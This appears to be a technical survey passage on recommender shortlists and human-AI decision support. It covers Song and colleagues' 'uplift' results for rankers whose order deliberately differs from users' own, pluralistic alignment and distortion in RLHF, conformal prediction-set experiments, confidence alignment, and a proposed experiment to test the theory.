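Uplift is easy to achieve when people agree about everything they value. Suppose that all types give positive value to the same few items, in the same order, and disagree only about the worthless ones. Song and colleagues prove that a ranker as accurate as the people achieves uplift if its target begins with the valued items in that order and the ranker shows more than one item but not all of them. Their proof assumes that each shortlist is equally likely to come from the ranker and from the person's own top k, which is false if the ranker and the person order the worthless items differently. The result still holds, because a different order of those items can only help the person, by the theorem on swapping two worthless items.

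When each person values only her favourite, an error-free ranker achieves uplift if its shortlist contains everyone's favourite and leaves out at least one item. Each person can still pick her favourite, and she has fewer items to pick by mistake. In the opening example, that shortlist is {A, B}. If there are more favourites than places on the shortlist, no error-free ranker can achieve uplift, because somebody's favourite is always missing.

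In general, even deciding whether any ranker achieves uplift is NP-hard. The proof uses another network problem, *vertex cover*. A vertex cover is a set of points that includes at least one end of every connection. Song and colleagues create one type of person for each connection, who values only the items for its two ends. Her true ranking puts those two items first, then the filler items, then the items for all the other points.

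If the network has a vertex cover of k points, an error-free ranker can show exactly those items. Everyone then sees at least one item she values, next to others that she almost never confuses with it, and does better than she would alone. If there is no such cover, every shortlist gives someone nothing, and a noisy ranker doesn't solve the problem. People in this construction choose well on their own, so the ranker can't show its most likely shortlist often, because that shortlist always fails the same person. The ranker would therefore have to be very random, but it would also have to be very accurate to show each person one of her two items nearly every time, and it can't be both.

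Song and colleagues add that the problem is NP-complete when k is constant, meaning that it is NP-hard and that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Their argument supports only the claim about checking. They derive the hardness from vertex cover, but when k is constant, a computer can find a vertex cover quickly by trying every set of k points.

### When only a noisy ranker helps everyone

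A ranker that errs can sometimes achieve uplift when an error-free one can't. Song and colleagues describe three types of people, whose favourites are A, B and C respectively, and a ranker that shows only two items. Without the ranker, the people are so noisy that they choose almost at random among all the items. An error-free ranker shows the same two items every time, so at least one type never sees their favourite, whereas a noisy ranker with the target A, B, C, … sometimes shows each of the three.

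Suppose the ranker puts A first half the time, B a quarter of the time and C an eighth of the time, which corresponds to φ_a ≈ 0.69. Someone whose favourite is C then finds it at least 1/8 · 1/2 = 1/16 of the time, which is more often than she would alone if there are more than 16 items. This bound leaves out the cases where the ranker puts C second. With those included, her chance is about one in six, and six items are enough for the ranker to help her (16.9% with it, 16.7% alone).

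The ranker's errors are a wasteful way to be fair, however, because they also put items on the shortlist that nobody wants. A ranker could instead alternate between well-chosen shortlists. With ten items and people who choose at random, the alternatives compare as follows:

| Ranker | A fans | B fans | C fans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| always shows A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% | 33.3% |
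| Mallows errors, φ_a ≈ 0.69 | 37.5% | 28.2% | 16.4% | 27.4% |
| alternates between {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C} | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The three types are equally common here. Alternating between the three shortlists achieves uplift without lowering the average, because all three are equally good on average. This is consistent with the result that an error-free ranker is best for utilitarian welfare, because any mixture of shortlists that tie for first place also ties for first.

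Randomness of either kind can help everyone only if people choose poorly on their own. A ranker that helps everyone also raises the average, and no ranker's average can exceed that of the best single shortlist. In Song and colleagues' example, with ten items, the three types have the true rankings A, B, C, …; B, C, A, …; and C, A, B, …. At φ_h = 0.5, each person finds her favourite 39.6% of the time alone and 44.0% with the alternating ranker. At φ_h = 1, she finds it 63.2% of the time alone, but the best shortlist averages only 52.5%, so no ranker, random or not, can help all three types.

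Song and colleagues expect small amounts of noise to achieve a lot, because occasionally including an extra item greatly helps those who want it and hardly affects those who can easily ignore it. In the opening example, a little noise does help the B fans more than it hurts the A fans, but not nearly enough to make the B fans better off than they would be alone. If the ranker's target is A, C, B and its accuracy falls from perfect to φ_a = 3, the B fans' chance rises from 0% to 3.7%, while the A fans' chance falls by only 0.7 points, to 83.7%. The B fans would need a chance above 66.5% to be better off than alone.

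Most generative AI tools use the same temperature for every query. The paper suggests varying it, with a lower temperature where opinions are more diverse. This seems backwards, because a lower temperature means less randomness, and the ranker in the example above needs randomness because people have more favourites than the shortlist has places.

### What uplift costs

Song and colleagues also simulated how much average utility is lost by requiring uplift. Each person valued six items at 1, 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0 and 0, in order of her preference. People's tastes were drawn from a Mallows model and differed only in the order of the top three items. The loss was greatest when about 90% of people shared one order and their accuracy φ_h was 1. The best ranker had a welfare of 0.989 without the uplift requirement and 0.954 with it.

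A shortlist of three reproduces both figures. The items are A to F, in the majority's order. Showing A, B and F gives an average of 0.9895, while showing A, B and C gives 0.9550. Showing F follows the logic of misalignment, since A and B are equally good for most people and F is the item they are least likely to pick by mistake. But about 5% of people have C among their two best items. With A, B and F, they get either 0.914 or 0.851, depending on their ranking, compared with 0.916 when choosing alone. Showing C helps them, but the majority may then pick it by mistake, and it is worth only half as much to them as A or B.

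The loss of 3.5% may be small because people in this simulation want similar things. In the opening example, the loss grows as the minority shrinks. If only 1% of people are B fans, achieving uplift means replacing {A, C} with {A, B}, which lowers each A fan's chance of success by 11 percentage points and raises each B fan's from 0% to 73.1%. A utilitarian would reject this trade. The argument for it is that a tool fails anyone it leaves worse off than having no tool, however few those people are. Requiring uplift in effect lets the smallest group veto a ranker. Song and colleagues leave designers to choose the goal that suits their setting.

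### The sushi study

Song and colleagues studied how the two goals conflict in real tastes, using a dataset in which about 5,000 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. They kept only five kinds, took each person's order of these five as her true ranking and simulated her errors with a Mallows model. The data contain no values, so they used *Borda* scores, giving a person's favourite 4 points, her next choice 3, and so on down to 0. An error-free ranker showed everyone the same three kinds, but no real people chose from these shortlists.

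Three rankers were compared. One maximised utilitarian welfare, one used the most common ranking as its target, and one maximised the number of people who did better with its help than alone. The last goal is weaker than uplift, which requires everyone to gain.

The welfare-maximising ranker helped substantially fewer people than the other two at most levels of accuracy. As people became more accurate, average utility rose with the welfare-maximising and most-common-ranking rankers, but rose and then fell with the ranker that maximised the number of people helped. Beyond a certain accuracy, all three rankers helped a shrinking share of people.

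The scoring explains much of this pattern. People who choose at random average 2 points alone, so they gain whenever the three kinds shown are better on average than all five. More accurate people gain less easily. Once φ_h is above about 0.57, a person averages more than 3 points alone, so she loses if the shortlist leaves out her favourite, because she can then get at most 3. At φ_h = 1, she gets 3.45 alone and gains if the shortlist contains her favourite, but loses otherwise, so the ranker that helps the most people has to show the three most common favourites. The welfare-maximising ranker also gives weight to second and third choices, so it may show a kind that many people quite like instead of one that fewer people love.

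This also suggests why average utility can fall as people become more accurate. With a fixed shortlist, people who choose more accurately should get more utility, as they do with the most-common-ranking ranker. Average utility presumably falls when the ranker switches to a different shortlist that helps more people but serves the rest worse.

Song and colleagues note that the most common ranking does fairly well by both measures, but this is weak evidence for using the most common ranking elsewhere. All 120 possible orders of the five kinds of sushi occur in the data, and the most common has only 126 supporters, or 2.5% of people. Another order has 119 supporters and would have produced a shortlist that shares only one kind of sushi with the current one. A slightly different sample of people could therefore have given this ranker a very different shortlist.

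### Aligning one AI model with many people

Researchers who train language models face a similar problem, which they call *pluralistic alignment*. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they ask many people which of two responses is better, fit a single scoring function to all the judgements, and train the model to score highly on it.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far this falls short of the best possible average utility, which Song and colleagues call utilitarian welfare. They measure the shortfall by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility from the trained model. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, average utility is half of what it could have been.

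Song and colleagues remark that such work often assumes that people know their own preferences. This describes the voting literature better than Gölz and colleagues' model, where users make errors when they compare responses, and the errors follow the Plackett–Luce rule for pairs. The main difference from Song and colleagues' model is that these errors affect the training data. The user then receives only one response, as with a shortlist of one, and so cannot choose wrongly.

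In the training data, errors turn out to be useful. If people never erred, someone who slightly prefers a response and someone who strongly prefers it would give the same answer every time. With errors, the person with the weaker preference gives the opposite answer more often, so a large number of answers contains some information about how much people care. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

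(1/(2s)) · (1 + exp(−1/s)) / (1 − exp(−1/s))

where s is the noise scale and all utilities lie between 0 and 1. This limit is 1.08 at s = 1 and 5.0 at s = 0.1. A method called Nash learning from human feedback reaches it. That method looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats in pairwise comparisons. When errors are small, RLHF has at least about twice this distortion, and it can do far worse when training must keep the model close to its starting point.

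Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how a trained model can end up with an answer that nobody particularly wants. Three equally common types of people value summaries as follows:

| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Short and long summaries have the highest average value. But direct preference optimisation, a common alternative to RLHF, ranks responses by how often they win comparisons, and medium summaries win slightly more than half of theirs. The method gives type C's mild preference for medium length almost as much weight as the strong preferences of the other two types.

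A shortlist reduces the conflict because it lets people use what they know about themselves. If the model shows both a short and a long summary, and people choose with Plackett–Luce errors at s = 1, average utility rises from 1.33 to 2.62. Choosing from all three lengths would give them 2.72. Types A and B each gain slightly from removing the medium summary, but type C gets nothing. The shortlist therefore gives a higher average than any single answer but doesn't achieve uplift.

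Offering a range of answers is one of three forms of pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues formalised. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) describes them: a set of responses may span the range of reasonable views, adapt to a chosen attribute, or match the distribution of views in a population. The paper objects that users normally see one response at a time, not the whole set. A ranker that shows a shortlist avoids this objection, but the user may then choose wrongly from it. She may do worse with two reasonable answers that she finds hard to tell apart than with one of them and an answer she can easily reject.

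Both lines of work also depend on knowing what people want. Song and colleagues assume that the designer knows every type's true ranking, values and share of the population, which designers rarely do. Shirali and colleagues prove that a designer cannot learn even the average value of each response from anonymous comparisons. They find that even a little information about who gave which answers, such as a second comparison from the same person, allows some improvement.

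### Giving different people different shortlists

A ranker that uses information about each user can serve people who want different things better than a single ranking for everyone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which there are two responses and two equally common types of user, each wanting a different response. Any single policy achieves an average utility of 1/2, whereas a policy that uses each user's type achieves 1. The paper's method learns from one comparison per user and the groups that user belongs to. The groups may overlap, and the amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups, though small groups need more. In a test with real ratings of four coffees and simulated comparisons, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning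 without group information.

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that personalisation can help people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off, and reports that personalised models outperform others by 15 to 30% on the LaMP benchmark. Gârbacea acknowledges the dangers of filter bubbles, of fixing people's current values in place and of psychological manipulation, and proposes keeping universal safety limits on whatever a model learns about its user.

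Gârbacea's view is compatible with Song and colleagues' warning that personalising can be harmful when people are noisy. Song and colleagues mean matching a ranker's order to the person's own, while Gârbacea means learning what each person wants. The opening example shows that learning what people want can be valuable without matching their order. A ranker that recognises A fans and B fans can show {A, C} to A fans and {B, C} to B fans, and everyone then finds her favourite 84.4% of the time instead of 73.1%. Each shortlist leaves out the person's second choice, which an aligned ranker would have shown her.

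The gain from personalised shortlists depends on identifying people reliably, because an A fan misidentified as a B fan never sees A. If the ranker identifies each person correctly with probability a, each person succeeds with probability 0.844 · a. Personalised shortlists beat showing everyone A and B only if a is above 86.6%. If a is below 78.8%, people would do better with no ranker.

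## What do experiments with people show?

The case for a misaligned ranker rests on proofs and simulations. No experiment with people appears to have tested it yet, and even Song and colleagues' sushi study combined real rankings with simulated choices. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which an algorithm narrowed people's options or gave them advice they could ignore.

### Choosing from an algorithm's shortlist

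Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, asked 2,751 people to identify the objects in distorted photographs. A classifier used conformal prediction to narrow 16 possible labels, such as chair, bear and truck, to a shortlist. People had to choose from the shortlist in the strict version, but in the lenient version they could also answer "Other" and pick any label. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier alone 84.8%.

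The strict version gave higher accuracy than the lenient one at every competitive shortlist length. Being able to choose a label outside the shortlist helps when the right label is missing from it. But people in the lenient version found a missing label less often than they answered wrongly when the right label was on the shortlist.

This supports the basic model of a ranker, in which the person has to pick from the shortlist. The model also fits the finding that, except on easy photographs, people were more accurate with shorter shortlists when the right label was included. However, the data can't show whether misalignment helps, because every shortlist consisted of the labels that the classifier rated highest for that photograph. No shortlist contained, for example, the classifier's first and third choices without its second.

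Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also looked for the best list length without assuming any noise model. They assumed instead that someone who finds the right label on a long list would also have found it on a shorter list that contained it. Each answer therefore gives information about many of their system's 120 possible settings, and about seven answers are enough to learn something about all of them. The assumption holds in Song and colleagues' model, where a person's order for a shortlist comes from one ranking of all the items. The setting they found gave higher accuracy than one from an earlier method that assumed a formula for people's errors. A misaligned ranker designed from an assumed noise model could fall short in the same way.

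### Leaving out the label people confuse

De Toni and colleagues' greedy algorithm comes closer to deliberate misalignment, because it uses data about which labels people confuse. They tested it on the same collection of photographs at four levels of distortion. They simulated the people in this test, using the error rates of real people working alone.

| Distortion | Person alone | Classifier alone | Best conformal shortlist | Greedy shortlist |
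|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| 95 | 85.9% | 89.5% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| 110 | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| 125 | 60.3% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

Having a shortlist raises accuracy by 6 to 26 percentage points. Choosing its contents to avoid confusion adds at most another 1.4 points. By comparison, in the three-item example at φ = 1, the misaligned target added 4.8 points to the aligned ranker's gain of 2.8. The greedy algorithm may add less here because conformal shortlists vary in length, and a confident classifier can already leave out most of the confusing labels.

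A further test with artificial data shows how the greedy shortlists help. For the four labels examined, they put the right label next to its most confusing rival only a third to a half as often as the conformal shortlists did, although they were longer overall. But the simulated people in all these tests followed exactly the error model that the algorithm assumed. Real people may not, so the gain could be smaller in practice.

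### Narrowing down actions

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extends the strict shortlist to a series of decisions. In its experiment, 1,600 people played a total of 16,000 games in which a fire spreads across a grid of 100 forest tiles. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile. An AI agent scores the burning tiles, and the player may choose only among those whose scores are close enough to the best one, with a number ε setting how close. At ε = 1 the player has a free choice, and near ε = 0 the AI in effect decides.

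Players did best with ε around 0.1. Their average reward, which counts every tile that catches fire as a loss, was 29.65% better than that of unaided players and 2.31% better than the AI's. The gain over unaided players is hard to doubt, but the gain over the AI is less certain because the researchers picked the best ε from dozens of values using the same games they used to measure the gain. Still, the difference from the AI was statistically significant (p = 0.01), and several values of ε beat both the AI and the unaided players.

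This game is more like choosing a film than the photograph task is, because the second-best tile may be almost as good as the best. But the shortlists again contained the AI's top-ranked options, so the result is about how much freedom to give people, not which options to hide from them.

### When a shortlist does harm

A strict shortlist can leave out the right answer and so make someone fail who would have succeeded alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm and give a method for keeping it below a limit that the designer sets. Using predictions from two studies with people, they find that a designer has to trade accuracy against harm.

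Misalignment does not have to make this trade-off worse. In the three-item example with φ = 1 for both parties, every top-aligned ranker leaves out x_1 9.0% of the time. The person would have found x_1 on her own in about two thirds of those cases, so the ranker harms her 6.0% of the time. The aligned ranker prevents a mistake 8.8% of the time, while the misaligned ranker with target x_1, x_3, x_2 does so 13.5% of the time. When only x_1 has value, the misaligned ranker prevents more mistakes without causing more harm.

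### Are shortlists good decision aids?

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, doubt that we know how a shortlist helps people decide. If a doctor sees accurate probabilities for each diagnosis and has no other information, it is clear how she should use them. A conformal shortlist doesn't show which of its diagnoses are more credible, so the best way to use it is undefined. In an earlier image-labelling study that they cite, some participants reached their own answer before checking whether it was on the list, while others used the list to limit what they considered.

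Song and colleagues' model covers only people who limit their choice to the list. In that model, people given an unordered list do no worse than they would by their own judgement. However, an accurate ranker's order could have helped them, and an experiment that hides the order cannot measure that missed benefit.

Hullman and colleagues also object to judging decisions by how often they are right. A doctor who follows up the most likely diagnosis has decided well even if the patient has something else. Mistakes also vary in seriousness, and missing a melanoma is worse than an unnecessary appointment. The photograph studies treat all wrong labels as equally bad, which corresponds to top-item recovery, the case most favourable to misalignment. They provide no evidence about people who would be almost as happy with their second choice.

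### Alignment of confidence

Some experiments find that alignment makes an algorithm more useful, which seems to contradict the case for misaligned rankers. But the word has a different meaning there. Consider an AI that gives a probability a that a card is red, while a person has her own confidence h that it is red. The AI's confidence is aligned with hers if a rise in a, in h or in both never makes red less likely. The *maximum alignment error* measures the worst violation:

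largest value of P(red given a and h) − P(red given a′ and h′), over all a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′

Suppose an AI gives each card in a group a 60% chance of being red. Of these cards, 70% are red when the person's own confidence in red is 40%, but only 50% are red when it is 70%. If both cases are equally common, the AI is perfectly calibrated, because 60% of the cards are red overall. But red is less likely when the person is more confident in it, so anyone who assumes the opposite will misjudge some cards. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez developed this theory in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), which found reversals of this kind in real data on three tasks, including recognising sarcasm.

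The same two researchers then tested it in a card game with 703 people. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, showed each player 21 cards from a pile of 65 and asked for the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. The player then saw the AI's probability and could change her guess. Three groups had the same calibrated AI but saw differently selected cards:

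| Cards shown | Maximum alignment error |
|---|---|
| Fair sample | 0.06 |
| Colours skewed away from the AI's probability | 0.10 |
| Colours skewed towards the AI's probability | 0.20 |

Among players whose first guess was not the best one, those in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end up with the best guess than those in the worst-aligned group. However, the groups also saw different evidence, so alignment was not the only difference between them.

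A fourth group provides a cleaner test because its cards were selected in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but the researchers had adjusted the AI's probabilities using data from 302 other players. The adjustment lowered the alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 and made players about 2 percentage points more likely to end with the best guess. The evidence for this gain was strong when players' first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. Complete alignment might help more, since the adjustment removed less than half of the error.

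*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment between the two confidences also lets a learner more efficiently find the best way to combine them. In data from two studies with people, a learner that assumed perfect alignment could still learn faster when only a weaker form of alignment held.

None of this conflicts with the theory of misaligned rankers, because alignment of confidence concerns whether a person can interpret a probability she sees, while alignment of rankings concerns which items reach her shortlist, whether or not she sees any probabilities.

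The same algorithm can even have aligned confidence and a misaligned ranking. At φ = 1, the ranker with the target x_1, x_3, x_2 orders the person's best two items correctly 84.4% of the time, and she does so 73.1% of the time. Call these two items A and B, and suppose each is equally likely to be the better one before anyone ranks them. The chance that A is better then depends on who puts it first:

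| Who puts A above B | A is better |
|---|---|
| both | 94% |
| only the ranker | 67% |
| only the person | 33% |
| neither | 6% |

The chance rises whenever either of them switches to A, as alignment of confidence requires.

### Agreeing with people or correcting them

When people are free to ignore an algorithm, its usefulness also depends on whether they trust it. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, model a person who follows her own judgement when she is confident. When she is unsure, she accepts the AI's answer with a probability equal to how often the AI agrees with her when she is confident. This rule is an assumption based on earlier studies of trust.

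A more accurate AI can then produce worse decisions. Suppose one AI is right in 90% of the cases where she is unsure but disagrees with her in 30% of the cases where she is confident, so she follows it in only 70% of the unsure cases. If she is right half the time on her own when unsure, she gets 0.7 · 90% + 0.3 · 50% = 78% of the unsure cases right. With an AI that is right in only 80% of the unsure cases but never disagrees with her when she is confident, she would get 80% right.

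Amin, Yin and Khanna prove that no single model can be best at both agreeing with a person and correcting her when the two goals call for different models. As a model approaches the greatest possible agreement, each further gain in agreement causes a larger loss of accuracy in the cases where she needs help. If the two goals continue to conflict, the accuracy lost per unit of agreement gained has no upper limit. The proof covers a standard kind of statistical model trained with logistic loss.

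Their remedy is to train two models. One imitates her answers in cases where people tend to be confident, and the other learns the correct answers in cases where they tend to be unsure. For each new case, the system shows the more confident model's answer. They tested it on 4,054 photographs of everyday objects and dog breeds, with human decisions simulated from 4,644 real annotations. On their own, the simulated people were right 65.1% of the time.

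| AI | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree with people | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained to correct people | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for joint accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, the more confident one answers | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The remedy gives the best joint result, but in this test the two models do best without the person, when they are 7.5 percentage points more accurate. The comparison also favours the remedy because it uses two networks and the alternative uses only one.

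"Aligned" has yet another meaning here, since a model that imitates a person's answers learns her mistakes too, unlike an aligned ranker. Still, the problem of trust could affect misaligned rankers. A person can't ignore a strict shortlist, but users of a film service can search for something else or cancel their subscription, and they may do so if they notice that films they like keep disappearing from their recommendations.

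### How often people and AI do better together

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, cited in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), found that human–AI teams frequently fail to beat the better of the person and the AI working alone. That finding is partly out of date because AI systems have improved a great deal since. But a stronger AI is also harder for a team to beat, so newer models do not necessarily make complementarity easier to achieve.

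One of the more encouraging results comes from Baek and colleagues' own classroom experiment, in which 69 participants ordered stock for a simulated shop. Participants earned an average of 0.534 on a normalised scale when they saw a language model's recommendation and reasoning before each order. The model alone earned 0.482, and participants who saw only the output of a standard stock formula earned 0.466. When the model placed the orders and participants could only give it guidance every four periods, earnings were 0.464.

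Average performance can rise even if no participant does better than both the model and their unaided self, because weak participants may copy the model while strong ones ignore it. Baek and colleagues rule this out by deriving a lower bound on the share of participants who did better with the model than either they or the model would have done alone. They estimate that this share was at least 30 to 60%, depending on the version of the game.

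Being free to overrule the AI helped people in the stock game but lowered their accuracy in the photograph study. One likely reason is that participants in the stock game could notice problems the model had missed, such as orders that never arrived. In the photograph study, people rarely knew when to distrust the shortlist. A film ranker may fall in between, since people have information about their own mood that the ranker lacks, but they can't easily tell what it has left out.

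The disappointing record also matters less for personal choices. An AI cannot simply replace a person in deciding what she enjoys, so the relevant comparison is often between how well she does with the AI and without it. In Amin, Yin and Khanna's test, people did 10 percentage points better with the AI than without it, although they still did worse than the AI alone.

### How to test the theory directly

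A direct test needs items whose value the researchers know but participants can judge only imperfectly, such as clouds of dots. Participants would briefly see the clouds and choose one, and x_1 would be the cloud with the most dots. The researchers could set the prizes separately from the number of dots, so that they could change the values without changing how similar the clouds look.

1. In a pilot, the researchers adjust the numbers of dots until people order neighbouring clouds correctly about 73% of the time and the largest and smallest about 84% of the time. This matches φ_h = 1.
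2. They randomly assign 300 new participants to three equal groups. One group sees all three clouds, one sees two picked by an aligned ranker, and one sees two picked by a ranker with the target x_1, x_3, x_2. Both rankers are simulated, with φ_a = 1, and the clouds appear in random positions.
3. Each participant makes 60 choices. In half of them, the clouds are worth 100, 0 and 0 points, and in the other half 100, 90 and 0. Participants know which prizes apply.

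If people behave as the Mallows model assumes, the average number of points per choice will be:

| Prizes | All three clouds | Aligned ranker | Target x_1, x_3, x_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0 | 66.5 | 69.3 | 74.0 |
| 100, 90, 0 | 88.5 | 91.3 | 85.9 |

The better ranker should change with the prizes alone.

These predictions follow mostly by arithmetic from the pilot, so the experiment would mainly test the assumptions behind them. Participants might look more carefully when the second cloud is worth nothing, in which case their errors would depend on the prizes. Over 60 rounds, they might also learn patterns in the ranker's output and use them. Two clouds may also be easier to judge than three, which would make both rankers look better relative to no ranker but would not bias the comparison between them.

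Detecting the difference between 69.3 and 74.0 with 80% power requires about 1,400 independent choices per group. The design provides 3,000 per group for each set of prizes, which allows for some similarity among one person's choices. At the photograph study's cost of about 3.7 pence per answer, all 18,000 choices would cost roughly £660, plus the prizes.

A follow-up could use films or meals, where the true ranking is unknown. Participants would rank the same items on several different days. The researchers would build the rankers' targets from half of these rankings and judge the participants' choices by the other half, so that the same errors would not affect both. After watching or eating what they chose, participants would also rate it. They should be free to look beyond the shortlist and to turn the ranker off, because a ranker that picks better films is of little use if people stop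 using it.
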